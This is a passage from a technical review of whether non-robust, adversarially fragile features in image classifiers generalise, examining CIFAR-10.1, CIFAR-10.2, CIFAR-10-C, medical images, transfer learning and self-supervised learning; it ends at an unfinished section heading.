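The conclusion of Ilyas and colleagues also assumes that fragile features mean nothing to people, which entanglement calls into question. "The network detected the texture of the dog's nose" is a meaningful explanation, and it is faithful as long as the network responds to that texture and not to a detail that accompanies it. Even an artefact can have a clear explanation. In the experiments with noise masks, "the network recognised the mask that the researchers had added to every dog" is accurate and easy to understand, although nobody could check it by looking at the picture. People can also understand Goh's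 linear features through their weights and statistics. Their conclusion is therefore most convincing for explanations that depend on a viewer recognising something in a picture.

Carter and colleagues found that even an adversarially trained network could make confident predictions from sparse sets of pixels that look meaningless to people, so removing non-robust features might not be enough to make explanations meaningful.

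Recent work has not settled what these features mean to people. Gorton and Lewis, and Bereska and colleagues, made measurements with sparse autoencoders in 2025, but these don't show whether a person could say what a dictionary entry represents. In the position paper *CNNs Don't See Shape*, Kayyam (2026) describes the literature as still divided over whether vision models recognise objects by shape or by texture, and argues that convolutional networks without feedback connections will keep favouring local texture whatever data they train on, and that only new architectures can change this. Earlier experiments described by Malhotra and colleagues suggest otherwise, since networks trained on suitably altered ImageNet pictures came to prefer shape. But they also found that such a network lost this preference when another feature became more predictive in a new task.

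Even if Kayyam is right, a bias toward texture doesn't make a network's decisions incomprehensible, because people can see fur and feathers. The argument of Ilyas and colleagues depends on whether a description such as "fur texture" captures the exact pattern the network uses. Researchers could test this by editing only the described texture and checking whether the network's answer changes as expected.

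## Does success on the test set carry over to newly collected images of the same kind?

When researchers train networks on relabelled CIFAR-10 images, they nearly always measure accuracy on the same 10,000 test images. A high score could be due to luck, to years of choosing networks by their scores on these images, or to quirks that the test images share with the training images.

### Luck

If a network is right with probability p on independently drawn images, its accuracy on n of them has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). Ilyas and colleagues obtained 43.7% with D_det on the 10,000 test images, which gives a standard error of 0.5 percentage points and a 95% margin of about ±1 point. A network that guessed would average 10% with a standard error of 0.3 points, so 43.7% is more than 100 standard errors above guessing. On 2,000 images the margin would be ±2.2 points, still small compared with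 the 33.7-point gap between the network and guessing.

The margin of error accounts only for the choice of test images. Differences in method matter more than that choice, since Crawford and colleagues got only 33.4% when they repeated the experiment. Both groups used the same test images, so the replication cannot show whether those images are typical.

### Reused test images and near-duplicates

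Researchers have compared thousands of networks on the CIFAR-10 test set and kept the designs that scored best, some of which may have won because they happened to suit these particular images. For D_det, such selection could raise the measured accuracy only slightly. The best of a million classifiers guessing at random would score only about 11.5%. Someone who combined the feedback from many attempts could do better, but Ilyas and colleagues used an ordinary ResNet-50 and reported its accuracy at the end of training.

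Some test images are also almost the same as training images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, found about 800 of them, or 8% of the test set. They counted two images as near-duplicates if both showed the same object in the same pose, even if the zoom, colours or position differed slightly. Most classifiers got 99% to 100% of these images right. If a network scores 93% overall and 100% on the near-duplicates, its accuracy a on the remaining images follows from

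0.93 = 0.92 · a + 0.08 · 1

which gives 92.4%. The near-duplicates therefore add only 0.6 points to an ordinary score.

Memorising a near-duplicate harms a network trained on D_det, because that training image has the shifted label. But the classifier used to alter the images was trained on the same image with its correct label, and Kumano and colleagues showed that a student network can recover labels that its teacher had only memorised. Even if the D_det network got all 800 near-duplicates in the test set right in this way, it would need 38.8% accuracy on the remaining images to reach 43.7% overall.

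### Why a shared artefact passes the test

An artefact of how the images were collected is harder to rule out. Suppose the faint grid left by compression software, from the earlier example, appears in 60% of ship photographs and 5% of the photographs in each other class. An image with the grid then has a 57% chance of being a ship, 0.6 / (0.6 + 9 × 0.05), compared with 10% for an image picked at random.

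A random split puts the grid on 600 of the 1,000 ships in the test set, give or take 15. A network that has learned to detect the grid will therefore do well on the test set too. It will also do well on any further random sample from the same pool, because the grid is equally common there. A larger sample would only give a more precise estimate of how common the grid is.

### How CIFAR-10.1 was collected

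To get images that had not been used to train or select any network, Recht and colleagues drew on Tiny Images, the collection from which Krizhevsky's team had built CIFAR-10. Every CIFAR-10 image has an exact copy in Tiny Images, so they could look up the search term used to find it. They kept the 25 most common terms for each class, which together account for more than 95% of CIFAR-10.

Matching these search terms matters because a class is less varied than its name suggests. The most common search term for airplanes is "stealth bomber", and fire trucks, unlike dump trucks, are mostly red. A new set with more airliners and dump trucks would have tested classifiers on different visible features as well as different photographs.

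One researcher took the role of the students who had originally picked the images. For each search term, this researcher looked at the existing CIFAR-10 images, then chose new ones from the pool, following the original instructions. A second researcher took the role of Krizhevsky's team and rejected images that were unclear or broke the rules. They then drew a random sample from the roughly 9,000 candidates, matching CIFAR-10's mix of search terms.

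They then removed near-duplicates within the new set and between it and CIFAR-10, checking the ten closest matches for each new image by eye. They stopped at about 2,000 images because a larger set might have forced them to use poorer pictures that the students had passed over. They ran no classifiers on the images until they had finished the collection.

CIFAR-10.1 is therefore a test of same-source generalisation, and a compression grid would appear in it as well.

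### Accuracy falls, but the ranking holds

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) report that a wide range of published classifiers were all less accurate on CIFAR-10.1 than on the original test set, by 3 to 15 percentage points. The table shows seven of them. AutoAugment and Cutout are ways of varying the training images, and random features is an older method that does not train its filters. The last column, calculated from the accuracies, shows each classifier's error rate on CIFAR-10.1 divided by its error rate on the original test set.

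| Classifier | Original test set | CIFAR-10.1 | Drop in points | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 2.8 times |
| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1% | 93.0% | 4.1 | 2.4 times |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 | 2.5 times |
| ResNet, 110 layers | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 2.3 times |
| VGG, 15 layers | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 | 2.2 times |
| cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 | 2.0 times |
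| Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 1.9 times |

The order of the classifiers hardly changed, and a straight line fits the results well:

new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7%

The 95% interval for the slope is 1.63 to 1.76, so each point gained on the original test set comes with about 1.7 points on the new one. The 2018 study of 30 classifiers found a similar slope of 1.62. More accurate classifiers lose fewer points on the new images, but their errors increase by a larger factor, so whether they perform better under the change depends on the measure.

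### Why test-set reuse is an unlikely cause

Recht and colleagues divide the drop into three parts. In terms of accuracy, A, their equation is

A(old test) − A(new test) = [A(old test) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(new test)]

The original images were drawn from distribution D, and the new images from D′. The first bracket is the inflation caused by reusing the old test set, the second is the difference between the two collections, and the third is sampling error on the new images. With about 2,000 images, sampling error is far too small to explain drops of 8 points.

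If reusing the test set had caused the drop in accuracy, later classifiers should have lost the most, because they followed more years of tuning on the same images. Gains on the old test set would then have brought smaller and smaller gains on the new one, giving a slope below 1, but the actual slope is well above 1.

Reuse of the test set could still have inflated every score by about the same amount. Recht and colleagues say that testing for this would probably take images set aside at random when the dataset was first made. They came close to that with cross-validation, retraining three networks with the old test images included in the training data and holding out a different fifth of the original training images each time. The VGG network scored between 93.5% and 94.0% on the held-out images and 93.6% on the old test set. The other two did slightly better on the held-out images than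 on the old test set. So the 10,000 official test images don't seem unusually easy for networks that researchers tuned on them.

That leaves a difference between the collections. Recht and colleagues tried to identify it and mostly failed. A network they trained to tell the original test images from the new ones reached at most 53.1% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Adding half of the new images to the training set of a VGG network raised its accuracy on the other half only from 84.9% to 85.1% in one trial and 85.4% in another. Retuning the network's training settings raised its accuracy by about half a percentage point.

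A network trained to tell the two sets apart failed. It might have succeeded if a non-robust feature, such as a faint pattern, had been common in one set and missing from the other. But it had only 3,200 training images, so it could have missed a weak or rare pattern.

### Selection and difficulty

The new images may be harder. Recht and colleagues found that small differences in how images are selected can greatly affect accuracy on ImageNet, where they built new test sets in a similar way. At least ten paid online workers judged whether each candidate image showed a given class. The researchers then made three sets of correctly labelled images from the same candidates. On the set whose images workers had selected 73% of the time on average, average accuracy was 11.8 points below the original level. It was 3.2 points below on the set with an 85% selection rate, and 2.1 points above on the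 set with a 93% rate.

The set with the largest drop was meant to match the selection rates of the original ImageNet images. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom and colleagues objected to this kind of matching because rates measured with few workers per image are noisy, and matching on noisy rates can make the new set harder.

For example, suppose that workers select clear images 80% of the time and doubtful ones 50% of the time, and that clear images make up 90% of the original set but only half of the new candidates. Now take images that exactly seven out of ten workers selected. Their true selection rate averages 0.78 if they come from the original set but only 0.69 if they come from the new candidates, because more of the new images are doubtful ones that happened to be selected more often than usual. Matching the measured rates would therefore let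 in too many doubtful images.

This calculation doesn't apply directly to CIFAR-10.1, because Recht and colleagues didn't use worker votes to choose its images. The two researchers who chose them may still have been slightly more lenient than Krizhevsky's students, but there are no votes from which to estimate the difference.

A small test with people suggests that the new images, which seem harder for networks, are no harder for people. Recht and colleagues took the images that the most classifiers had got wrong, about 5% of each test set, and asked nine graduate students to label them without knowing which set each came from. The students averaged 77.2% accuracy on the original images and 78.0% on the new ones, but the test included only 115 new images.

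One would expect this pattern if networks used faint signals that are less reliable in the new images, while people used shapes that are just as clear as before. A more ordinary explanation is that the new images may contain more unusual poses or backgrounds, which people can deal with easily and CIFAR-10 classifiers cannot.

### Why the results fall on a line

In the 2018 study, Recht and colleagues show that a different mix of easy and hard images can produce a straight line. Suppose that every classifier makes κ times as many errors on hard images as on easy ones. If hard images make up a share p of the old test set and q of the new one, then

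new error rate = old error rate × (1 − q + κq) / (1 − p + κp)

The ranking stays the same, and the best classifiers lose the fewest points. But the formula also means that every classifier's errors increase by the same factor, whereas in the table the factor ranges from 1.9 to 2.8.

Their 2019 model fits better. Each image has a difficulty τ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A classifier with skill s gets the image right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Its average accuracy is then

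Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

Suppose that the new images are harder on average but vary in difficulty as much as the old ones. Applying the inverse function, Φ⁻¹, to both accuracies then gives

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = Φ⁻¹(original accuracy) − c

with the same c for every classifier. For the seven classifiers in the table, c lies between 0.42 and 0.47, so their results look very much as if the new images were harder for all of them by the same amount. Recht and colleagues stress that the model is an illustration and not a proven explanation. It treats difficulty as a single number, so it can't show which features became less reliable.

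### CIFAR-10.2 and a thousand classifiers

Another group later collected CIFAR-10.2 from the same pool, using different people to select the images. It contains 12,000 images, with a suggested split of 10,000 for training and 2,000 for testing. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) evaluated 1,060 classifiers on both new sets. After Φ⁻¹ was applied to the accuracies, a straight line explained 99.5% of the variance on CIFAR-10.1 and 99.7% on CIFAR-10.2.

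The classifiers included old methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels an image by finding the most similar training images. Partly trained networks and networks trained on as few as 1,000 images also fell on the line for CIFAR-10.2. The drop therefore depends mostly on how accurate a classifier is on the original test set, whatever method it uses.

Part of the drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10.2 may come from the images and their labels rather than from the features classifiers use. *Deephys* (2023) reports accuracy about 10% lower than on CIFAR-10 and attributes this to many mislabelled and difficult images. Individual units in the network, such as one that responded to dogs and another to planes, reacted to nearly the same content in both sets. A classifier that correctly recognises a mislabelled image is marked wrong, so these images lower every classifier's measured accuracy.

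Miller and colleagues also tested networks trained only on ImageNet, which includes CIFAR-10's classes. They enlarged the test images and limited the networks' answers to the relevant classes. These networks had never seen CIFAR-10 training images, so they could not have learned signals from them. They still did worse on CIFAR-10.2 than on the original test set, but the drop was smaller than for networks trained on CIFAR-10. After further training on CIFAR-10, the ImageNet networks fell on the same line as the rest.

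Miller and colleagues conclude that networks do worse on the new images partly because those images are harder, and partly because training on CIFAR-10 biases networks towards patterns that work better on its own test set. This is good evidence that some signals become less predictive even on new images from the same pool. The experiment doesn't show whether these are fragile signals or visible ones, such as a typical background.

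### Fragile under attack need not mean unreliable on new images

It may seem that a signal which a tiny change can reverse could hardly survive a new round of collection. A mathematical model by Miller and colleagues helps to show why it might. Images of two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, are scattered around the points μ and −μ with standard deviation σ in every direction. In the new collection, μ becomes αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and σ becomes γσ. A classifier takes the sign of θ·x, with θ scaled to length 1. Its accuracies are then related by

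Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(original accuracy) + (β/γσ) · θ·Δ

The first term is the same straight line for every classifier. The second is usually small, because two unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so θ·Δ is typically about 1/√3072, or 0.018.

An attacker, by contrast, chooses the direction that does the most damage. An L2 change of 0.5 against θ lowers the classifier's output by 0.5. A random change would have to be about 28 long, roughly the length of a whole photograph, to move the output as much. Differences between collections that are unrelated to a particular fragile signal will therefore hardly affect it.

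However, real collections do not differ in random directions. A change in image-shrinking software, for example, could affect the fine detail that a classifier uses. The model also applies a single α to robust and fragile signals, so both weaken equally. If fragile signals weakened more, the classifiers that used them most would fall below the line.

### Robust and standard classifiers on the new images

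Adversarially trained networks allow a rough check because their training penalises the use of fragile signals. If such signals mostly failed on new images, a robust network should do better on those images than an ordinary classifier with the same original accuracy. Recht and colleagues tested the L∞-robust network of Mądry and colleagues on CIFAR-10.1, and its accuracy fell almost exactly on the line relating original to new accuracy for the other classifiers.

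Mądry and colleagues reported 87.3% accuracy for their network on the original test set. The formula for the line gives 74.8% on CIFAR-10.1, a drop of 12.5 points. A standard network with 95% accuracy would drop only about 7 points, to 87.9%. However, ordinary classifiers with accuracy as low as the robust network's also lose a lot. The cuda-convnet network in the table, for example, started at 88.5% and lost 11 points. The robust network's larger drop therefore doesn't mean that robustness does harm on new images.

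The standard network's lead over the robust one is more informative. On these estimates, it grows from 7.7 points on the original test set to 13 on CIFAR-10.1. If the lead came entirely from fragile signals that existed only in the original images, it would disappear on new ones. Some of the lead probably has other causes, such as adversarial training's greater need for data, and growth in that part could hide a decline in the part that comes from fragile signals.

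One robust network is also very little evidence. Ordinary classifiers can miss the line by more than a point. In the 2018 study, a DenseNet scored 87.6% where the line predicted 89.2%. The 1,060 classifiers of Miller and colleagues include no adversarially trained networks that would add to the comparison. For ImageNet, Miller and colleagues cite earlier work in which adversarial training and other robustness methods gave no advantage over ordinary training on the new test set that Recht and colleagues collected. This agrees with the CIFAR-10 result, but for a different dataset.

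The size of the drops also limits how badly widely used signals can fail. Suppose the best classifier in the table relied only on fragile signals for a tenth of its correct answers, and these signals were missing from CIFAR-10.1. It would have lost about nine points, even with some lucky guesses, but it lost 2.9. Either such signals mostly carry over or the classifier rarely depends on them alone, and the size of the drop can't show which.

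### The experiment that would settle it

A direct test would measure how well networks that had learned from non-robust features classify the new images. Ilyas and colleagues, and the researchers who repeated their experiments, report accuracy on the original test set. Nobody seems to have published CIFAR-10.1 or CIFAR-10.2 results for networks trained on D_det, D_rand or D_NR, though such a result could easily be missed in an appendix.

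The experiment would take little effort, but it needs a suitable comparison. The straight-line formula doesn't work for accuracies this low, since it predicts about 1% for a network that scores 43.7% on the original test set. If c stays at 0.45, the difficulty model predicts 27% for the D_det network. But a classifier that guesses scores 10% on any balanced test set, and a line adjusted to pass through that point gives about 37%. A better comparison would be a second network, trained on a small number of correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images until it also reached 43.7% on the original test set. Both networks could then be tested on CIFAR-10.1.

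If both networks scored about the same, that would mean the fragile signals in D_det carry over to new images from the pool about as well as ordinary features do. If the D_det network did clearly worse but still beat 10%, the signals would carry over only in part. A score near 10% would mean that they were specific to the images in CIFAR-10. That would be surprising after the success on a randomly chosen test set, and would suggest that the signals came from how Krizhevsky's students selected pictures.

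A better score than the comparison network's would not prove that fragile signals are especially reliable. Miller and colleagues point out that mixing a good classifier's answers with random guesses gives a result above the usual line. If half the answers came from the Wide ResNet in the table and half from guessing, accuracy would fall only about three points, from 53.0% on the original test set to 49.9% on CIFAR-10.1. A D_det network might behave similarly if it recognised some images well and had almost no useful signal for the others.

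The shifted labels provide another check that doesn't depend on a second network. Some of the D_det network's answers match the true class, and others match the shifted class, which is consistent with using the visible content. If the new images were simply harder, both shares would probably fall. If only the fragile signals had weakened, the true-class share would fall and the shifted-class share would rise.

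With the 2,000 images of CIFAR-10.1, each accuracy has a margin of error of about ±2 points. Using all 12,000 images of CIFAR-10.2 would reduce it to less than one point, provided no network had trained on them. Researchers would also have to train each network several times, because results for D_det vary widely between set-ups. They could test networks trained on D_rand and D_NR the same way, but those scores would be harder to interpret because robust features can contribute to both.

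Both new sets come from Tiny Images, so the signals the D_det network uses could be artefacts of that collection even if the network did as well as the comparison network.

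## Do the features still work with other image sources and other ways of learning?

Researchers need pictures of the same ten classes from another source to test whether fragile signals exist outside Tiny Images. They have also varied the learning method to see whether networks that learn without labels can use the same signals.

### The same classes from ImageNet

Darlow, Antoniou and colleagues (2018), in *CINIC-10 Is Not ImageNet or CIFAR-10*, combined the 60,000 images of CIFAR-10 with 210,000 ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes. They shrank the ImageNet photographs to 32 by 32 pixels and split the collection into training, validation and test sets of 90,000 images each. The ImageNet images have nearly the same distribution of colour intensities as those from CIFAR-10.

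CINIC-10's full test set can overstate how well a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 handles a new image source. Besides 70,000 ImageNet images, it contains all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images that the classifier has already seen. For example, if the classifier gets 70% of the ImageNet images right, 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images and 100% of the CIFAR-10 training images, its overall score is 76%, six points higher than its score on the ImageNet images. The file names record where each image came from, so researchers can test on the ImageNet images alone.

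Even on those images, a drop in accuracy could have several causes. Darlow and colleagues note that the pictures are noisier than CIFAR-10's and not always cropped and centred, and that the deer class includes some cows and goats. A classifier that labels one of those cows "horse" may be using sensible visible features. The images are also harder even for a network trained on both sources. A ResNet-18 trained on CINIC-10's training images got 9.7% of the test set wrong, about twice the error rate of Carter and colleagues' ResNet18 on CIFAR-10.

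The software used to shrink the photographs may also have changed their fine detail. Researchers could isolate this effect by shrinking the same ImageNet photographs with several programs and testing one classifier on every version.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) compared robust networks on datasets including CINIC-10. But the networks differ in more than robustness. In an early version of the ranking for L∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, the top two networks used extra training data and scored 91% to 92% on unaltered images. The third used no extra data except synthetic images and scored 88.5%. If the top two also did better on the ImageNet pictures in CINIC-10, the extra data might be the reason.

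As with CIFAR-10.1, a more direct test would be to measure how well networks trained on D_det classify CINIC-10's ImageNet images.

### Noise, blur and fog

CIFAR-10-C contains the CIFAR-10 test images degraded in 15 ways, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions are usually visible and are not designed to fool a particular network.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, tested five versions of a Wide ResNet on these images. One was trained normally and another adversarially. A third had a low-pass filter in front of the network, which removed most of the fine detail, and a fourth had a high-pass filter, which removed only the broadest patterns. The fifth was trained with AutoAugment, which varies the training images by a learned mixture of transformations. The table gives accuracy for some of the corruptions,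 averaged over the five severities, and the last row covers all 15 corruptions.

| Test images | Standard | Adversarially trained | Low-pass | High-pass | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3% | 87.3% | 92.4% | 93.8% | 96.9% |
| Brightness | 94.9% | 87.1% | 90.0% | 92.8% | 96.4% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | 81.9% | 88.1% | 94.6% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% | 69.2% | 78.1% | 95.3% |
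| JPEG compression | 80.1% | 85.4% | 84.1% | 64.0% | 81.4% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 85.3% | 91.6% | 62.3% | 70.7% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 82.1% | 89.3% | 64.5% | 88.4% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% | 74.5% | 53.7% | 78.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% | 87.7% | 47.4% | 76.2% |
| Average of all 15 | 77.3% | 81.0% | 83.0% | 67.5% | 86.1% |

The standard network's accuracy fell by 19 points on average, while the adversarially trained network's fell by about six and ended slightly higher. The adversarially trained network was more accurate on eight of the 15 corruptions.

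Whether the adversarially trained network or the standard one looks better overall depends on the measure. Yin and colleagues also divided each network's error rate on every corruption by the standard network's, then averaged the ratios. By this measure the adversarially trained network was 8% worse. Easy corruptions count heavily in this average. On brightness changes, for example, the adversarially trained network's error rate was 13.0%, two and a half times the standard network's 5.1%.

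The comparison may also be unfair to current robust networks. The one in the table scored only 87.3% on unaltered images, while the ten most robust networks in *VanillaBench* for an L∞ budget of 8/255 average 93.65%. Those ten are exceptions, though, and the average across all the robust networks listed for that budget is still 12 points below the best standard classifier.

### Why fine detail helps in fog and hurts under blur

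Yin and colleagues explain the pattern by the spatial frequencies that each corruption changes. Fog and reduced contrast mostly affect the low frequencies, which carry the overall layout of light and dark. Blur and pixelation affect the high frequencies, which carry fine detail. Random noise disturbs all frequencies equally, but it swamps the fine detail because that is weak in photographs. A network that recognises a truck partly by sharp edges can still use them in fog but loses them under blur. Adversarial training makes a network depend more on the overall layout, so it becomes more accurate on blurred images and less accurate on foggy ones.

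Researchers added one wave pattern at a time to test images, each with an L2 norm of 4, and measured the errors. The standard network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network withstood high frequencies much better but was slightly more sensitive to the lowest. When stronger noise was confined to the lowest frequencies, the standard network made fewer than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one.

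This explanation has limits. Yin and colleagues also trained a network on images with random noise that had the same mix of frequencies as fog, but this made it worse at classifying foggy images. Its accuracy on the most severe fog was 46.3%, compared with 74.3% for the standard network. They suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because low frequencies contain most of the content of a photograph.

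The difference between robust and non-robust features does not fully explain the results either. The low-pass network had a higher average than the adversarially trained one, but Yin and colleagues point out that removing high frequencies does not protect a network against adversarial attacks. AutoAugment did best, without adversarial training or any loss of accuracy on unaltered images. A standard network's failures on corrupted images must therefore be partly due to a lack of variety in its training images.

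A feature that fails on the corrupted images in CIFAR-10-C could still work well on photographs from another source, such as a present-day phone. A fine fur texture, for example, may be present in every sharp photograph of a cat, whoever took it, but disappear when someone blurs the picture. Conversely, a dataset artefact in the low frequencies, such as a typical background colour, might survive blurring but be absent from another collection.

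### Medical images

In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) tested networks trained only on fragile signals on corrupted images, though they did not use CIFAR-10. They used five datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images: tissue slides, chest X-rays, retinal scans, CT slices of organs and breast ultrasound. They shrank all the images to 32 by 32 pixels.

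They followed the procedure for D_rand, with a Wide ResNet and an L∞ budget of 4/255, and altered only the images that the first network had classified correctly. On unaltered test images, the networks trained on the altered images scored well above chance on all five datasets. They reached 59.2% on the tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on the chest X-rays, where it gives 50%. (These are balanced accuracies, which give every class equal weight.)

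Because the labels were random rather than shifted, faint traces of robust features may explain part of these scores, as they did for D_rand. Mouton and colleagues assume that the fragile features are the only systematic signal left, but they did not test this with a shifted-label version.

They then tested all the networks on MedMNIST-C, which degrades the test images with noise, blur, compression, contrast changes and similar corruptions. The table shows the results for the two datasets where ordinary networks lost the most compared with adversarially trained ones.

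| Dataset | Training | Unaltered images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | Standard | 88.6% | 24.9% |
| Tissue slides | Adversarial | 76.1% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans | Standard | 82.9% | 27.7% |
| Retinal scans | Adversarial | 72.6% | 60.9% |

The accuracy of the networks trained only on fragile signals fell to just above chance on most of the corrupted datasets. On the corrupted chest X-rays, however, they still did well, and the adversarially trained network had no advantage over the standard one. Across the datasets, adversarial training reduced accuracy on unaltered images by between 2% and 12%. On corrupted images, standard networks were between 8% and 33% less accurate than adversarially trained ones on most datasets.

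Mouton and colleagues conclude that fragile features improve ordinary accuracy but harm performance when the distribution changes. Their evidence for the first claim is good, although adversarial training may lose accuracy for other reasons. The second claim holds only for artificial corruptions, as they acknowledge. Images from another hospital would better test whether the signals exist outside the original collection. Mouton and colleagues also didn't train the standard networks on corrupted images or add similar variations, which could have narrowed the gap, as AutoAugment did on CIFAR-10-C.

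### Moving ImageNet networks to CIFAR-10

Another way to change the source is transfer learning, which means training a network on one dataset and reusing what it has learned on another. This is unrelated to the transfer of adversarial examples between networks. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) compared standard and robust ImageNet networks on 12 other datasets, including CIFAR-10.

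In the stricter version of the test, the researchers keep the network fixed. They enlarge each CIFAR-10 image to ImageNet size, record the activations in the last layer before the output, and train only a linear classifier on them. In the other version, training on CIFAR-10 can adjust every weight in the network.

| Original ImageNet training | Network fixed | All weights adjusted |
|---|---|---|
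| Standard | 81.29% | 97.72% |
| Robust | 95.50% | 98.70% |

The robust networks did better both times, even though they are less accurate on ImageNet. One standard network scored 73.7% on ImageNet and, after all its weights had been adjusted, 96.1% on CIFAR-10. A robust network with the same architecture scored 56.8% and 97.3%.

The gap of 14 points with a fixed network is unusually large among the 12 datasets, so it is weak evidence that only robust features carry over to new datasets. On photographs of flowers, for example, the difference was only 0.2 points. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, so the enlarged versions are blurry and lack the fine detail of a real ImageNet photograph. This puts a standard network that depends on such detail at a disadvantage, even if the detail would be equally useful in sharp pictures of the same objects.

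Salman and colleagues found that networks trained with an L2 budget of 3 worked best for CIFAR-10, while budgets about ten times smaller usually worked best for the sharper datasets. When they shrank the other datasets to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged them again, accuracy depended on the training budget in almost the same way as for CIFAR-10. They regard this as support for their explanation but not as proof.

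Enlarging the image also means that the same budget allows smaller changes to the original. If software turns each pixel into a block of 7 by 7 identical pixels, a change to the small image becomes seven times as large in the L2 norm, so a budget of 3 on the enlarged image corresponds to about 0.43 on the original. That is close to the 0.5 that Ilyas and colleagues used for D_det. A network trained to withstand changes of that size has learned to ignore many of the signals that count as fragile on CIFAR-10, yet a linear classifier using its features still reaches 95.5%.

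The experiment doesn't show whether fragile features learned on CIFAR-10 still work on images from another source. All the networks were trained further on CIFAR-10 with correct labels, and because this adjusted all their weights, even the robust networks could have learned to use CIFAR-10's own fragile signals.

### Learning without labels

The experiments so far all train networks with labels at some stage, and most of them do so from the start. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that a truly useful feature should also help networks that learn in other ways. They took three methods of self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from pictures alone:

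- In contrastive learning, the network learns to give similar activations to two randomly cropped and recoloured versions of the same picture, and different activations to other pictures.
- In masked-image modelling, it learns to fill in hidden patches of a picture.
- A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from a picture.

Li and colleagues used each method to train a network on their own versions of D_R and D_NR, the sets of images rebuilt from the activations of a robust or a standard classifier. They then added a linear classifier and trained it on the same images with their labels. Finally, they measured accuracy on the test set and divided it by the accuracy of a network that had gone through the same steps with ordinary images:

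relative score = accuracy after training on rebuilt images / accuracy after training on ordinary images

A score of 1 means the rebuilt images were as good as ordinary ones for that learning method. Li and colleagues judge a feature by its worst score because they argue that a truly useful feature should work with every method. They also tested on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes.

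| Training images | Masked-image modelling | Contrastive learning | Diffusion | Supervised learning | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, robust | 0.896 | 0.791 | 0.831 | 0.880 | 0.791 |
| CIFAR-10, non-robust | 0.307 | 0.433 | 0.512 | 0.914 | 0.307 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, robust | 0.691 | 0.775 | 0.861 | 0.880 | 0.691 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust | 0.134 | 0.074 | 0.141 | 0.645 | 0.074 |

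(For Tiny-ImageNet, Li and colleagues print worst scores of 0.672 and 0.134, which don't match their own rows. The table gives the lowest number in each row.)

The non-robust CIFAR-10 images worked slightly better than the robust ones for learning with labels, but much worse under all three methods that learn without labels. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one learning method and do not capture anything essential about the images. They compare these features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that an attacker adds to training images so that a network associates it with a class.

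### What the low scores measure

The comparison with a backdoor fails because a planted mark is absent from ordinary photographs. A network that had learned only the mark would do no better than guessing on the test set, but the supervised network trained on D_NR reached 91% of normal accuracy on unaltered test images. What it learned must therefore be present in those images and predict their labels. This is all Ilyas and colleagues require of a useful feature, since their definition doesn't mention a learning method.

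The low scores of the other methods may have more to do with how faint the patterns are. Ilyas and colleagues set no limit on the changes when they made D_NR, but Li and colleagues allowed an L2 change of only 0.5 in their non-robust images, while setting no limit for their robust ones. Their robust images therefore visibly show the labelled class, while their non-robust images are almost unchanged photographs of unrelated things.

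A photograph of a ship might contain a faint dog pattern and have the label "dog". A network learning to fill in hidden patches would gain little from detecting the pattern. If the photograph's pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.2, their squared differences from the average add up to about 123. A pattern with an L2 norm of 0.5 contributes 0.25, or 0.2% of that. The network can fill in the patches almost perfectly by learning what ships and water look like. The same is true of a diffusion model, and a network in contrastive learning can match two versions of the picture using only the ship.

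The linear classifier then receives activations that mostly reflect the ship, together with the label "dog". Across the whole set, the visible content is almost useless for predicting the labels, so the classifier has to rely on the dog pattern, which the activations may barely reflect. In supervised learning, the labels shape every layer, so the network learns even a faint pattern if it predicts them.

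Training the linear classifier on ordinary photographs with correct labels would help separate these explanations. The networks trained on D_NR without labels were mostly shown normal ships, dogs and trucks, so their activations might still support an accurate classifier. Li and colleagues' formula for usefulness seems to require this training, since it evaluates the linear classifier on the original dataset, but they trained the classifier on the altered images.

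Even the lowest non-robust score on CIFAR-10, 0.307, corresponds to accuracy above the 10% expected from guessing, as long as masked-image modelling reaches at least 33% on ordinary images. The label-free methods therefore probably picked up some useful signal, although a little of it could come from visible content.

Li and colleagues nevertheless found a real difference between robust and non-robust features. A network can learn the shape of a dog from unlabelled images, whereas it seems to need labels to learn the faint patterns in D_NR. This would also help explain why people don't notice those patterns, if human vision develops largely without labels. But a feature that is hard to learn without labels can still predict the class, in CIFAR-10 or in other datasets.

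### Fragile features that other methods find

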